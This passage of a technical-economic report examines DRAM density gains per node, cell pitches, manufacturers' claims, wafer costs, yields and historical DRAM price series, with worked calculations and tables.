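The steps up to 1z raised density by 20% to 25%, and most of the later ones raised it by 27% or more, even though the cells themselves have become harder to shrink. The shrink factor is the new feature size divided by the old one. Choe's *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond* puts Micron's factor at 0.75 to 0.85 for many years and at 0.92 for 1z. The number of cells per unit of area rises by the inverse square of the factor, so a node used to add 38% to 78% more cells, while 1z added only 18%. Semiconductor Engineering gives 0.87 as Micron's usual factor before 1z, which would mean the gain fell less, from 32% to 18%.

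Much of the recent improvement in density came from changes to the other circuits on the die. From 1α to 1β, Micron's cell area fell from 0.001672 to 0.00133 µm², enough for 26% more cells in the same space, while density rose by 42%. The rest of the gain came from reducing the share of the die not occupied by cells. Choe describes a similar, earlier change within a single node, a version of Micron's 1x DDR4 die called 1xs, which kept the same cells and became smaller only through changes to the surrounding circuits.

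Samsung's density rose 2.3-fold from 1x to 1b, although multiplying its four node-to-node gains gives 2.5-fold. The product is higher because it leaves out the density lost when the comparison switches from one die to another on the same node. On 1y, Samsung's 12Gb LPDDR5 die was 5% less dense than its LPDDR4X die, and on 1z the 16Gb die was 4% less dense than the 12Gb one. New memory types need more circuitry to transfer data faster, so some of each node's gain goes into speed. The 2.3-fold figure is the relevant one for how much memory a wafer yields.

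### What is known about 1c

SK hynix's 1c GDDR7 die is 33% denser than Samsung's 1b GDDR7 die. Part of that gap could come from differences between the companies' designs rather than between the nodes, although their ordinary 1b dies were within 4% of each other in density.

A DDR5 die would be a better guide to the memory in servers and PCs, and 1c DDR5 chips are already on sale. TechInsights has examined one from SK hynix in *Quick Look at SK hynix D1c DRAM Node* (2026) and one from Micron in *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM*. Both dies hold 16Gb, but TechInsights has not made their areas public. Raising SK hynix's 1b density of 0.421 Gb/mm² by a third would give about 0.56 Gb/mm², or a die of a little under 29 mm². Raising the density of Micron's 1β phone die by the 30% that Micron claims for 1γ would give 0.57 Gb/mm². Both figures are projections and should not be listed beside measured values.

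The 0.59 Gb/mm² for SK hynix's LPDDR6, the successor to LPDDR5X, is also a projection. SK hynix did not disclose the die's area or density, so Ahmad and colleagues estimated the density from the improvement in GDDR7. Two calculations from published numbers give about 0.59. GDDR7 usually has around 70% of the density of LPDDR5X, and dividing the GDDR7 figure of 0.412 by 0.7 gives 0.59. Increasing the 0.447 for Samsung's 1b phone die by a third gives 0.60, or 0.58 with the consistent figure of 0.436.

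Either way, the calculation assumes that LPDDR6 is as dense as LPDDR5X on the same node, which seems optimistic. An LPDDR6 die has two sub-channels, so it needs two sets of some control circuits. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that this duplication takes up about 5% of the die area. Samsung's prototype loses more density than that, reaching 0.360 Gb/mm² on what they believe is 1b. A one-third increase from there would give only 0.48 Gb/mm². Without a measurement, the density of a 1c LPDDR6 die could be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.59 Gb/mm².

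### From gain per node to gain per year

Samsung's density rose 2.3-fold from 1x to 1b, or 23% per node. Those four steps took seven years, measured by the start of mass production, which works out to about 13% a year. Dating the chips by the phones they came from gives a slightly lower rate. Density rose from 0.237 in the Galaxy S10 in early 2019 to 0.436 in the Vivo X200 Pro in late 2024, or between 11% and 12% a year.

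Extending the series to 1c makes little difference to the annual growth rate. SK hynix planned volume shipments of 1c for 2025, nine years after Samsung's first 1x chips. If phone memory on 1c reaches 0.59 Gb/mm², density will have tripled since 1x, growing 13% a year. If it reaches only 0.48 Gb/mm², the rate will be 11%.

These rates are between the two long-run claims in the previous section, and much closer to Patel and colleagues' 7% a year than to the 23% that Adrian's ALLPCB article gives for conference prototypes.

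The GDDR7 chips are another example of how conference dates can mislead. Density rose from 0.192 to 0.412 between the 2024 and 2026 meetings, or 46% a year by conference date. Samsung's 2024 chip was made on an older node, 1z, which was already in phones in January 2021. Micron had begun 1z production in 2019. Measured from 2019 to the first year of 1c shipments, the same increase is 14% a year.

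The slowdown since the last century comes far more from smaller density gains per node than from longer gaps between nodes. Chip capacity grew by 41% a year from 1970 to 2000. Samsung introduced a new node every 21 months on average from 1x to 1b, and at that pace each node would have to add 84% to density to match the earlier growth. Even with a new node every year, density would grow by only 23% a year if each node added 23%, as Samsung's did.

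The time between nodes has mattered more since 1z. In early 2021, Tom's Hardware said DRAM makers introduced a new process roughly every year, and it expected Micron's 1δ, the node after 1γ, in 2024 or later. In February 2025, Micron was only shipping samples of 1γ. The next table dates Micron's nodes by its announcements, which refer to volume production for 1z and 1α but to samples for 1β and 1γ. Each interval could therefore be wrong by several months.

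| Micron's step | Density gain | Time since previous node | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1z to 1α | 28% (measured) | about 17 months | 19% |
| 1α to 1β | 42% (measured) | about 22 months | 21% |
| 1β to 1γ | 30% (claimed) | 27 months | 12% |

If Micron's 1γ had followed 1β after 17 months, its 30% density gain would have equaled 20% a year. Samsung's record up to 1b is less clear. The company took 20 months to go from 1x to 1y, nearly four years to advance two nodes from 1y to 1a, and less than two years to go from 1a to 1b.

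Micron's rates for 1α and 1β are well above Samsung's average partly because Micron was catching up. According to Choe, Micron's 1x cells were the same size as those on Samsung's older 2y node, and its 1x DDR4 die had only 0.167 Gb/mm². Micron had caught up by 1b. Samsung's 13% is therefore a better measure of how fast the most advanced products improved.

### Manufacturers' claims

Micron publishes a density gain for each node, so others can check its claims against dies. Tom's Hardware reported that Micron announced a 40% improvement for 1α over 1z "at mature yields", with roughly 10 percentage points coming from more efficient design. One of Micron's product pages still gives 40%, but *1γ (1-gamma) DDR5 DRAM*, a Micron technology brief from February 2025, gives 28% for the same node.

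The lower figure agrees with the measurements. Micron's DDR4 density rose 28%, from 0.247 Gb/mm² on 1z to 0.315 on 1α. A 40% gain would have required 0.346 Gb/mm², or an 8Gb die of 23.1 mm², but TechInsights measured 25.41 mm². Even compared with Micron's least dense 1z die in these sources, a 16Gb LPDDR4 chip at 0.234 Gb/mm², the 1α die is only 35% denser. Micron may have been thinking of a product that nobody has measured, or its forecast may have been too high.

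For 1β, unlike 1α, the measured gain exceeded Micron's figure. Micron claimed more than 35%, in the wording that ECN published. TechInsights found the die 42% denser than Micron's 1α die of the same capacity for LPDDR5 and LPDDR5X, and 38% denser than the 1α DDR4 die. Over the two nodes together, the claimed gains of 40% and 35% compound to 89%, close to the measured 86% rise in the density of Micron's phone dies, from 0.234 Gb/mm² on 1z to 0.435 Gb/mm² on 1β.

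Micron (2025) announced that 1γ provides over 30% more bits per wafer than 1β. According to a footnote, the figure comes from comparing overall bit density on wafers from the two processes. Bits per wafer rise slightly faster than density because smaller dies waste less of the wafer's round edge. If the starting die is the size of Micron's 1β phone chip, the formula for dies per wafer shows that 30% more bits per wafer requires only 29% more density. The footnote does not mention yield. If 1γ wafers have more defective dies than 1β wafers, the gain in working bits is smaller.

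Samsung claimed that manufacturing productivity for its 12Gb 1z die was more than 15% higher than for the 1y version. The die's density turned out to be 22% higher. The two figures can differ because productivity also depends on yield and processing time.

Yole Group's *Technology, Process and Cost Comparison* independently found that Samsung's 1a was about 31% denser than 1z and that the 16Gb die was 22% smaller. TechInsights' areas give 30% and 23%. Yole Group's two figures are slightly inconsistent, since a die 22% smaller is 28% denser. Yole Group may have measured to a different edge of the die for each figure. TechInsights measured the 1a die as 46.95 mm² inside its seal, a ring around the circuits, and 47.64 mm² out to the cut edge, a difference of 1.5%.

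### How the choice of die changes the result

Samsung's 1z dies range in density from 0.192 Gb/mm² for GDDR7 to 0.299 for DDR4, with phone memory in between. The DDR4 die is 56% denser than the GDDR7 die, a bigger difference than any single node has brought. Graphics memory has to run very fast, so circuits other than cells take up more of its die.

Comparing different LPDDR generations can distort the calculated gain from a new node, as Samsung's LPDDR6 prototype shows. It holds 16Gb on 44.5 mm², or 0.360 Gb/mm². If it was made on 1b, as Ahmad and colleagues believe, it is only 5% denser than the 1a LPDDR5X die, whereas comparing LPDDR5X dies on both nodes gives a gain of 28%. The prototype is also 17% less dense than the 1b LPDDR5X die, so the density of Samsung's latest phone memory would appear to have fallen between 2024 and 2026. The LPDDR6 die is 8 mm² larger, and its extra sub-channel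 circuits explain about 2 mm² of the difference. Ahmad and colleagues suspect other problems with the chip.

The same thing happened when DDR5 replaced DDR4. SK hynix's 1z DDR4 die had a density of 0.296 Gb/mm² and its 1a DDR5 die 0.304, a gain of 3% in a full node. Choe thought the design of the first DDR5 dies was still immature, and all three makers built them on nodes that were no longer their newest. Some of the 39% that SK hynix gained from 1a to 1b may therefore come from a more mature design.

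Density also varies with die capacity, but not in a consistent direction. On Samsung's 1y node, the 8Gb LPDDR5 die had a density of 0.205 Gb/mm² and the 12Gb die 0.224, probably because some circuits take up the same area however many cells they serve. TechInsights' *Revolutionary 32 Gb DRAM Chip* likewise found Micron's 32Gb die on 1β slightly denser than the 16Gb one. On Samsung's 1z, however, the larger die was less dense. The density gain from 1y to 1z therefore ranged from 10% (8Gb LPDDR4X to 16Gb LPDDR5) to 33% (8Gb to 12Gb LPDDR5), depending on which of these dies are compared, even though the cells became 15% smaller in every case.

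Smaller cells do not make a die denser if the designer uses the freed space for something else. Samsung makes HBM4, its newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, from 1c dies. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the smaller cells freed space for the additional vertical wires that HBM4 needs. A post on SemiWiki describes an enlarged 1c die with more room for those wires.

Some published densities are also wrong. Choe's 2019 article lists 0.332 Gb/mm² for a Samsung graphics die on 1x, which would have been a record at the time. At that density, cells of about 0.0025 µm², the size CXMT uses on its equivalent of 1x, would have to cover 89% of the die. Cells cover roughly half to two thirds of the phone, DDR4 and DDR5 dies measured here.

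### Cell pitches and node names

DRAM makers call their cell layout 6F², but the pitches and areas that TechInsights measured show that cells on 1b occupy nearly 8F².

| Die | Wordline × bitline pitch (nm) | Cell area (µm²) | F (nm) | Cell area ÷ F² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT G1 | 61.0 × 72.0 | 0.0044 | 23.8 | 7.8 |
| CXMT G3 | 46.6 × 54.2 | 0.0025 | 18.0 | 7.8 |
| Samsung 1y | – | 0.00231 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
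| CXMT G4 | 41.7 × 47.9 | 0.0020 | 16.0 | 7.8 |
| Micron 1z | – | 0.00204 | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Samsung 1z | – | 0.00197 | 15.7 | 8.0 |
| Micron 1α | – | 0.001672 | 14.4 | 8.1 |
| Micron 1β | 34.0 × 39.0 | 0.00133 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| SK hynix 1b | 33.1 × 37.9 | 0.00125 | 12.6 | 7.9 |
| Samsung 1b | 32.6 × 37.6 | 0.00123 | 12.5 | 7.9 |

In every row that lists pitches, the bitlines are about 3F apart, as the 6F² layout requires, but the wordlines are about 2.6F apart instead of 2F. The cell area is therefore about 7.8F². Samsung's 1b cell, where F is 12.5 nanometres, has the same area as a 6F² cell with an F of 14.3 nanometres.

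The ratio has stayed close to 8 from CXMT's 23.8-nanometre process to 1b. Cell areas estimated from measured feature sizes are therefore too small, but the estimates still show correctly how much the cells shrank. From Samsung's 1y to its 1b, F fell from 17.1 to 12.5 nanometres, which implies 1.87 times as many cells per unit of area, close to the 1.88 calculated from the cell areas.

The nominal sizes behind the node names are less reliable. Hertz, writing for All About Circuits, lists 19 to 17 nanometres for 1x and 13 to 11 for 1z. Shrinking from 18 to 12 nanometres, the midpoints of those ranges, would fit 2.25 times as many cells in the same area. Samsung's feature size actually shrank from about 18 to 15.7 nanometres, which fits 1.3 times as many.

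Samsung later used its own rounded numbers, calling 1a a 14-nanometre process (ITPro, *Samsung's new 14nm EUV DDR5 DRAM in mass production*) and 1b a 12-nanometre one (AnandTech, *Samsung Kicks Off DDR5 DRAM Production on 12nm Process Tech*). If density scaled with the inverse square of those numbers, it would have risen 36% from 1a to 1b, but the measured rise was 28%. From 1x at 18 nanometres to 1b at 12, the same calculation gives a 2.25-fold rise, which happens to be close to the actual 2.3-fold rise for the die. Cell density rose only about 2.1-fold, and improvements elsewhere on the die made up the difference.

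### 1d and the 4F² cell

After 1c come 1d and then 0a, the earliest node at which Ahmad and colleagues expect the layout to change to 4F², late this decade. In a 4F² cell the transistor stands upright under the capacitor, so the cell takes up a third less area than a 6F² cell with the same F, and up to 1.5 times as many fit in the same space. This one-time gain equals a little over three years of ordinary progress at 13% a year. Achieving all of it requires the rest of the die to shrink by the same proportion. If only the cells of Samsung's 1b die shrank by a third, its density would rise by 24%. In an experimental 16Gb chip, Samsung put the sense amplifiers and wordline drivers on a second wafer bonded beneath the cells, which cut the area they add from 17.0% to 2.7%. Samsung has not published the chip's density, and the chip's upright transistors leak more charge. According to DIGITIMES's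 *Micron dismisses 4F-squared DRAM as CXMT presses ahead* (2026), CXMT is preparing 4F² for commercial production, but Micron argues that the difficulty of shrinking the capacitor cancels much of the cost advantage and prefers to continue with 6F² until it can stack cells in three dimensions.

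## Why cost per bit falls more slowly than density rises

A new DRAM node fits 20% to 40% more bits on each wafer, which would cut the cost per bit by 17% to 29% if nothing else changed. The actual fall is about 13% per node, or 5% to 9% a year, according to the best available figures. The fall is smaller because newer wafers cost more to process, yields start low, and a new node takes a year or more to become a company's main product. Manufacturers keep their wafer costs and yields secret, so these figures come from an outside model and from the few percentages that Micron gives investors.

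### What a new node does to the cost

For a move from one node to the next, the cost formula becomes a ratio. Leaving out test and packaging,

new cost per bit ÷ old cost per bit = wafer cost ratio ÷ (bits per wafer ratio × yield ratio)

If a new wafer holds 30% more bits, costs 15% more to process and has the same yield, the cost per bit falls by about 12% (1.15 ÷ 1.30 = 0.885). If the wafer cost had stayed the same, the cost per bit would have fallen by 23% (1 ÷ 1.30 = 0.769). The higher wafer cost removes half of the saving, and a 30% increase would remove all of it.

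If yields are equal and wafer cost does not fall, a 30% increase in density lowers cost per bit by at most 23%, because each bit still costs at least 1/1.3 as much as before. Press reports often omit this calculation. Tom's Hardware's *Micron unveils DDR5-9200 memory* suggests that the 30% higher density of 1γ may bring "a comparable decrease in production cost" once yields match those of 1β.

Testing and packaging reduce the saving further. A 16Gb chip on a new node needs much the same package and tests as a 16Gb chip on the old one, so their cost per bit hardly changes. If they make up a third of the total cost, as in the Worcester Polytechnic example, a 12% saving on the wafer lowers the total by only 8%.

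### Why newer wafers cost more

The capacitor is the main physical obstacle to shrinking the cell. In a narrower cell it has to be taller and thinner to hold enough charge, but tall capacitors are near the limit of mechanical stability, and their insulating film leaks if it gets much thinner. SemiWiki reported in 2019 that designers had lowered the minimum capacitance from 20–25 femtofarads to about 10 by improving the surrounding circuits. Lee and colleagues use 4 femtofarads for a 1b cell. According to Jung and colleagues, shrinking the cell also raises its resistance, which weakens the signal further.

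Manufacturers deal with these problems by adding process steps, which are often measured by the number of masks, the patterned plates used to project each layer of the circuit onto the wafer. Each extra mask adds another round of coating, exposure and etching. Jones (2020), in *Economics in the 3D Era*, found a large increase in DRAM mask counts beginning at 2y, the node before 1x. Part of the increase came from multi-patterning, which uses several rounds of processing to draw lines too fine for a single exposure. The rest came from the circuits around the cells, which needed more kinds of transistor to meet speed and power targets. Some of the extra wafer cost therefore paid for faster chips rather than higher density.

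Jones runs IC Knowledge, a firm that models chip manufacturing costs. According to SemiWiki's *Economics in the 3D Era*, the written version of the same talk, each new DRAM node used to cut the cost per bit by 30% and now cuts it by 13%. With nodes two years apart, these rates equal 16% and 7% a year. The model leaves out differences in yield and the costs of testing and packaging, and its figures for later nodes were forecasts in 2020.

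Most of this slowdown comes from slower density growth. Samsung's density rose by an average of 23% per node from 1x to 1b, which would cut the cost per bit by 19% if wafer prices stayed the same. Density therefore accounts for at least 11 of the 17 percentage points between the old saving and the new one. The remaining 6 points correspond to wafer costs rising about 7% per node (0.87 × 1.23 = 1.07). This split is rough because it combines modelled costs with measured densities.

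Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the most visible new expense. It uses much shorter-wavelength light, so one exposure can replace several rounds of multi-patterning. Samsung introduced it at the 1z node and Micron at 1γ. Each machine costs about $200 million, according to AnandTech's *Micron to Bring EUV to Japan*. Bits&Chips' *ASML Investor Day takeaways* reports that ASML, which makes the machines, expected in November 2024 that the number of EUV exposures for DRAM would rise from 5 in 2025 to 7–10 in 2030.

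The cost of a $200 million EUV machine, spread over seven years, is about $29 million a year. Assuming the machine makes a million exposures a year, each exposure costs about $29. Five exposures add $143 to the cost of a wafer, or 3% for the generic $5,000 wafer used earlier, and ten add $286, or 6%. Masks, materials and upkeep cost extra, but EUV also saves the cost of the steps it replaces. By this rough estimate, the machines alone can't account for a 15% increase in wafer cost.

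Under ASML's forecast, EUV spending per bit would also fall slowly, if at all. The company expected spending on EUV machines for DRAM to grow by 15% to 25% a year from 2025 to 2030, while the number of bits produced grows by 22% a year. At those rates, spending per bit would change by between −6% and +2% a year.

SK hynix researcher Seo Jae Wook has questioned whether EUV pays off with today's 6F² cells. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix says its 3D DRAM is half as expensive to produce* quotes Seo as saying that upright transistors would allow a process that halves "the cost of EUV processes". The headline applies the halving to the whole chip, but in the rough calculation above, halving the cost of five exposures saves less than 2% of the cost of a wafer.

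DRAM makers can't yet stack cells within a die, as flash makers do, so they have to pattern finer features for every increase in density. Flash makers can shape many stacked layers with one mask. In Jones's model, the average flash chip goes from 60 layers in 2017 to 512 in 2025, while its mask count rises only from 42 to 73.

The slowdown also lowers costs in one way, because manufacturers can use the same equipment for longer when more time passes between nodes. Micron (2018) cited longer gaps between DRAM nodes and more reuse of equipment as reasons for raising the assumed life of its DRAM equipment from five to seven years in 2016. This reduced depreciation, the share of the purchase price charged to each year, by about $100 million a quarter, equal to 3% of the company's cost of goods sold in fiscal 2017. Some of the decline in Micron's reported costs at that time therefore came from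 a change in accounting.

### Low yields at the start

A new node usually starts with more defects than the one it replaces. Ahmad and colleagues report that only around 50% of Samsung's 1c dies worked at the end of wafer processing in 2025, although the yield was gradually improving. The table applies different yields to the earlier example, in which a wafer holds 30% more bits and costs 15% more. The old node's 85% yield is an assumption.

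| Yield on the new node | Cost per bit compared with the old node |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% higher |
| 60% | 25% higher |
| 70% | 7% higher |
| 75% | about equal |
| 80% | 6% lower |
| 85% | 12% lower |

At a yield of 50%, each bit costs about 50% more on the new node than on the old one. The new node saves money only when yield exceeds 75%, so most of the saving depends on the last few percentage points of yield.

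For its HBM, Samsung went straight from 1a to 1c. If each of the two nodes brings the gains in the illustration, a bit costs 33% more than on 1a at a yield of 50%. The true increase is probably larger, since Samsung used some of the space it gained for additional vertical wires.

Shrinking a die enough to fit 30% more bits on the wafer should raise the yield slightly. If the number of defects per square millimetre stays the same, the yield formula from the first section, with n set to 1, gives an increase from 85% to 88%. A yield of 50% on the smaller die implies about seven times as many defects per square millimetre as on the old node.

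Micron told investors in fiscal 2024 that its 1β node had reached mature yields faster than earlier nodes. In March 2026 it said the same of 1γ, according to a transcript from MarketBeat (2026). Micron did not say what percentage counts as mature, so its yields can't be compared with Samsung's 50%.

### From a new node to the average bit

Manufacturers convert their factories gradually, so the cost of an average bit falls well after the first chips on a new node appear. TrendForce's *SK hynix 1c DRAM Reportedly to Overtake 1b as Main Process* (2026) cites figures from the Korean outlet Chosun Biz for the share of SK hynix's DRAM production on 1c:

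| Quarter | Share on 1c |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | 10% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 13% |
| Third quarter of 2026 (projected) | 24% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (projected) | 34% |
| First quarter of 2027 (projected) | 35% |

In that last quarter, two and a half years after SK hynix announced its first 1c chip, 1c is expected to overtake 1b, which will have 33% of production. Almost a third will still be on older nodes.

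If a 1c bit costs 12% less than the company's other bits, a 10% share lowers the average cost by 1.2% and a 34% share lowers it by 4.1%, so the average would fall by about 3% over those three quarters. If poor yields make a 1c bit cost 50% more at first, a 10% share raises the average by 5%. An industry official quoted in the TrendForce article warned that the change will be worthwhile only if yields improve and customers approve the chips on schedule.

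Micron seems to convert its factories faster. It reported that 1α was the largest node in its DRAM shipments by the spring of 2022, little more than a year after volume shipments of 1α began. In March 2026 Micron expected 1γ to make up most of its DRAM bits by the middle of the year, but TrendForce puts 1γ at about 19% of the company's production. If that figure counts wafers, the share of bits would be higher, because 1γ wafers hold more bits, but even with 30% more per wafer it would be 23%, far from a majority. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, or they must cover different products.

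A shift in the product mix can also hide a cost decline. S&P Global (2026), in notes on remarks by a Micron executive, reports that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, and that this ratio is rising. If an HBM bit costs three times as much as a conventional DRAM bit and HBM grows from 5% to 10% of all bits, the average cost per bit rises by 9%. That is enough to cancel a typical year's reduction, even if no individual product became more expensive.

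### Reported cost declines

Micron, whose fiscal year ends around the end of August, has given figures for its cost reductions in several years. The earlier figures come from its annual report for 2014, and the later ones from its remarks during fiscal 2024 and its *Fiscal Q1 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*.

| Fiscal year | DRAM | Flash (NAND) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | −25% | −22% | Cost per gigabit sold |
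| 2014 | −20% | −23% | Cost per gigabit sold |
| 2024 | High single digits | Low teens | Wafer processing, DRAM without HBM |
| 2025 (expected) | Mid- to high single digits | Low teens | Wafer processing, DRAM without HBM |

Micron later confirmed that its DRAM cost reductions for 2024 were at the high end of its original outlook. Its long-term expectation is for reductions in the mid- to high single digits, so these two years were not unusually bad.

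The drop from 20–25% to 5–9% overstates the slowdown. In July 2013 Micron bought Elpida, a bankrupt Japanese rival with lower manufacturing costs, whose factories made 9% of Micron's DRAM bits in fiscal 2013 and 54% in 2014. Micron also bought a large share of its DRAM from Inotera, a Taiwanese joint venture, at prices tied to the market, so its "cost" for those chips rose when DRAM prices rose. The newer figures, however, cover only wafer processing, where most of the savings from a new node arise, and would probably be lower if they included test and packaging.

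The comparison with flash is more reliable because the definitions of both columns changed in similar ways. DRAM and flash costs fell at about the same rate in 2013 and 2014. By 2024 DRAM costs were falling more slowly than flash costs, as one would expect if flash's stacked layers need fewer additional masks than DRAM's finer features do.

These percentages and Micron's density gains give an estimate of how fast its wafer costs rise. The gains of 28%, 42% and 30% from 1z to 1γ compound to a 2.4-fold increase in five and a half years, or 17% a year. With constant wafer costs and yields, the cost per bit would have fallen by 14% or 15% a year. A fall of 7%, the middle of Micron's range, implies that wafer costs rose by about 9% a year, or 17% per node. This is more than the 7% per node inferred from Jones's model, so the 15% in the illustration is plausible but towards the high end. Micron's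 cost per bit therefore fell only about half as fast as it would have with constant wafer costs and yields.

The estimate assumes that new nodes caused the reported declines, but other factors also affect costs. Micron does much of its manufacturing in Japan and warns that a stronger yen would raise its costs, so a weaker yen lowers them. Running a factory below capacity spreads its fixed costs over fewer wafers. Micron announced production cuts for fiscal 2023, which may have made the following year's cost reduction easier. Micron also has reason to describe its cost cutting favourably to investors, so the declines it reports are more likely to be too large than too small.

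### Inferring costs from prices and margins

Where manufacturers do not report changes in cost, outsiders can try to calculate them from prices and profits. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the goods sold. If the price and the margin are known for two years, the change in unit cost follows:

new unit cost ÷ old unit cost = (new price ÷ old price) × (1 − new margin) ÷ (1 − old margin)

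Micron's annual report for 2014 also gives the actual change in cost, so it can be used to test this method. The company's overall margin rose from 20% to 33% that year and its DRAM prices rose by 6%, so the method gives an 11% fall in unit costs. The reported fall for DRAM was 20%. For 2013, the method gives a fall of 20%, compared with the reported 25%. The method is inaccurate mainly because the margin covers flash as well as DRAM, and DRAM's share of sales rose from 48% to 68% between the two years.

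For fiscal 2018, when DRAM prices rose by about 35% and the margin rose from 42% to 59%, the same calculation gives a cost decline of 5%. Micron confirmed that its DRAM manufacturing costs fell that year but did not say by how much. Given the errors in 2013 and 2014, the true decline could easily be two or three times as large.

The method is even less useful when prices are high. Micron forecast a gross margin of about 86% for the last quarter of fiscal 2026, which leaves costs at 14% of revenue. A 7% reduction in costs would raise the margin by only one percentage point. Rounding the margin to a whole number can hide a change that small, and so can changes in price. Fortune (2026) reports that Micron's average DRAM price had risen by about 60% in the previous quarter alone.

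Few of the direct estimates are public. For example, Ahmad and colleagues keep their figures for wafer volumes, yields and costs by manufacturer and node in a separate memory model instead of publishing them in their article.

### The claim that smaller cells are no cheaper

Some researchers argue that the cost per bit has stopped falling. *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says that newer nodes reduce the size of DRAM cells "but not the per-memory-cell cost", because it is expensive to etch tall, narrow capacitors and to make transistors that leak very little charge. *Towards Memory Specialization* (Li, Abdurraman and colleagues, 2025) says that DRAM costs have stagnated for 15 years. *The Kernel's Write* (Shim, Mohr and Levis, 2026) attributes the plateau to fundamental technological limits, not to market conditions.

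Philip Levis of Stanford is an author of all three papers, so they aren't independent findings. None includes a breakdown of manufacturing costs. They are mainly about how much memory adds to the cost of a server, which depends on the price of memory, and that price can stay flat while manufacturing cost falls if profits grow.

For the manufacturing cost per bit to stagnate, wafer costs would have to rise as fast as density, so a Samsung 1b wafer would have to cost 2.3 times as much as a 1x wafer. Jones's ratio of 0.87 per node implies that it costs only about a third more. Micron's figures also contradict the claim of stagnation. Its cost reductions of 25% in 2013 and 20% in 2014 fall within the 15 years that Li and colleagues describe as stagnant, and even a decline of 7% a year would halve the cost in a decade.

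The move to newer nodes is weaker evidence against the claim when demand exceeds supply. A manufacturer then benefits from more bits per wafer even if each bit costs just as much to make, because it can sell more without building another factory. Ahmad and colleagues note that current prices encourage this. Micron's behaviour in a downturn is stronger evidence. In 2022 it was cutting production because demand was weak, yet it went ahead with 1β, and by fiscal 2024 it made the vast majority of its bits on 1α and 1β. With factories partly idle, it had no need for more bits per wafer. It may have moved partly to make faster and more efficient chips, but it also credited 1β with helping to lower its costs.

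There is good evidence that DRAM's cost per bit is falling more slowly than it used to. Jung and colleagues write that cost reductions have "slowed significantly", and a slide from Micron's 2022 investor day lists "reduced cost declines" among the effects of a slower Moore's Law, along with slower supply growth and a better trend in prices. Cost per bit can stop falling for a while when a new node's yields are still poor. For ordinary DRAM over several years, the evidence favours a slow decline in manufacturing cost over a plateau, but nearly all of the reported figures come from one company.

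## What memory prices show, and why price is not cost

The price of a DRAM bit fell by about a third a year until around 2010 and by 12% to 15% a year over the following decade. It began to rise in 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 contract prices for ordinary DRAM were at least five times as high as a year earlier. Manufacturing cost, which Micron expected to fall by 5–9% in fiscal 2025, had no comparable rise, so most of the price increase went into the makers' profits.

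### Who collected the prices

John C. McCallum, a retired computer science professor, compiled the longest price series from advertised prices. Bergal (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculated that the price per gigabyte in this series fell by about 36% a year from 1957, but by only 15% a year from 2010.

Ma and Patterson reprint the list in an appendix. Most entries give one product's seller, capacity and price. The entries come mainly from BYTE magazine in the 1980s and 1990s, then from PC Magazine, and since 2006 from the retailer Newegg's website. The prices are therefore what consumers paid for finished modules, and they include the circuit board, the shop's margin and sometimes shipping.

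The oldest rows are for other kinds of memory than DRAM. The 1957 entry is for transistor flip-flops, at a price equal to $411 billion per gigabyte, and the 1960s entries are for magnetic cores. The first row labelled as DRAM is a 4-kilobyte board for the Altair computer, priced at $264 in April 1975, or about $68 million per gigabyte. Starting from that board makes little difference to the rate of decline, since the price fell by 35% a year from then to January 2010.

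Objective Analysis, a firm that sells market research to investors, published a graph of average DRAM prices from 1991 to 2019. Bergal read the values off the graph and found that prices fell 33% a year over the whole period and 12% a year from 2010. These rates are close to McCallum's, but Bergal warns that the firm may have used McCallum's list or the same underlying data, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

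*Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?* (2018), by the market research firm IC Insights, reports that the price per bit across the whole DRAM market fell by 33% a year from 1978 to 2012 and by only 3% a year from 2012 to 2017. In 2017 alone it rose by 47%, the largest annual increase since 1978. The firm also reports that DRAM revenue grew by 77% that year and the number of bits sold by 20%. Dividing 1.77 by 1.20 gives about 1.47, which matches the 47% rise, so the price is revenue divided by bits sold, averaged over every type of DRAM and every kind of sale.

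| Series | What it records | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCallum | Advertised retail price of single products | −36% a year from 1957 | −15% a year from 2010 |
| Objective Analysis | Average price per gigabyte | −33% a year from 1991 | −12% a year from 2010 |
| IC Insights | Revenue per bit, whole market | −33% a year, 1978–2012 | −3% a year, 2012–2017 |

The earlier rates for McCallum and Objective Analysis cover the whole series, including the slow years at the end, so they slightly understate how fast prices fell before 2010.

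### How the choice of years changes the rate

IC Insights' 3% a year is much lower than the other two recent rates because its period ends with the jump of 2017. The firm's own numbers are enough to calculate what it would have found one or two years earlier:

- 2012 to 2017: 0.97⁵ = 0.859, so the price fell by 14% in five years, or 3% a year
- 2012 to 2016: 0.859 ÷ 1.47 = 0.584, a fall of 42% in four years, or 13% a year
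- Change in 2016: revenue fell by 8% and bits grew by 40%, and 0.92 ÷ 1.40 = 0.657, a fall of 34%
- 2012 to 2015: 0.584 ÷ 0.657 = 0.889, a fall of 11% in three years, or 4% a year

In the same series, prices fall by an average of 4%, 13% or 3% a year, depending on whether the period ends in 2015, 2016 or 2017. The 13% rate agrees with the rates Bergal found, but it comes from a period that ends with a 34% fall, which is no more typical than one that ends with a 47% rise.

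McCallum's price list allows the same test over a longer period. Ma and Patterson report that McCallum's website is no longer available. Their reprint of the list runs to July 2024, followed by a single price from April 2025. The table below uses the advertised prices of individual products.

| Period | First price per GB | Last price per GB | Annual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 to November 2012 | $19.50 | $3.75 | −44% |
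| January 2010 to May 2018 | $19.50 | $7.00 | −12% |
| January 2010 to July 2021 | $19.50 | $3.99 | −13% |
| January 2010 to April 2025 | $19.50 | $1.56 | −15% |
| January 2009 to April 2025 | $10.00 | $1.56 | −11% |
| November 2012 to May 2018 | $3.75 | $7.00 | +12% |
| November 2012 to July 2021 | $3.75 | $3.99 | +1% |
| November 2012 to April 2025 | $3.75 | $1.56 | −7% |

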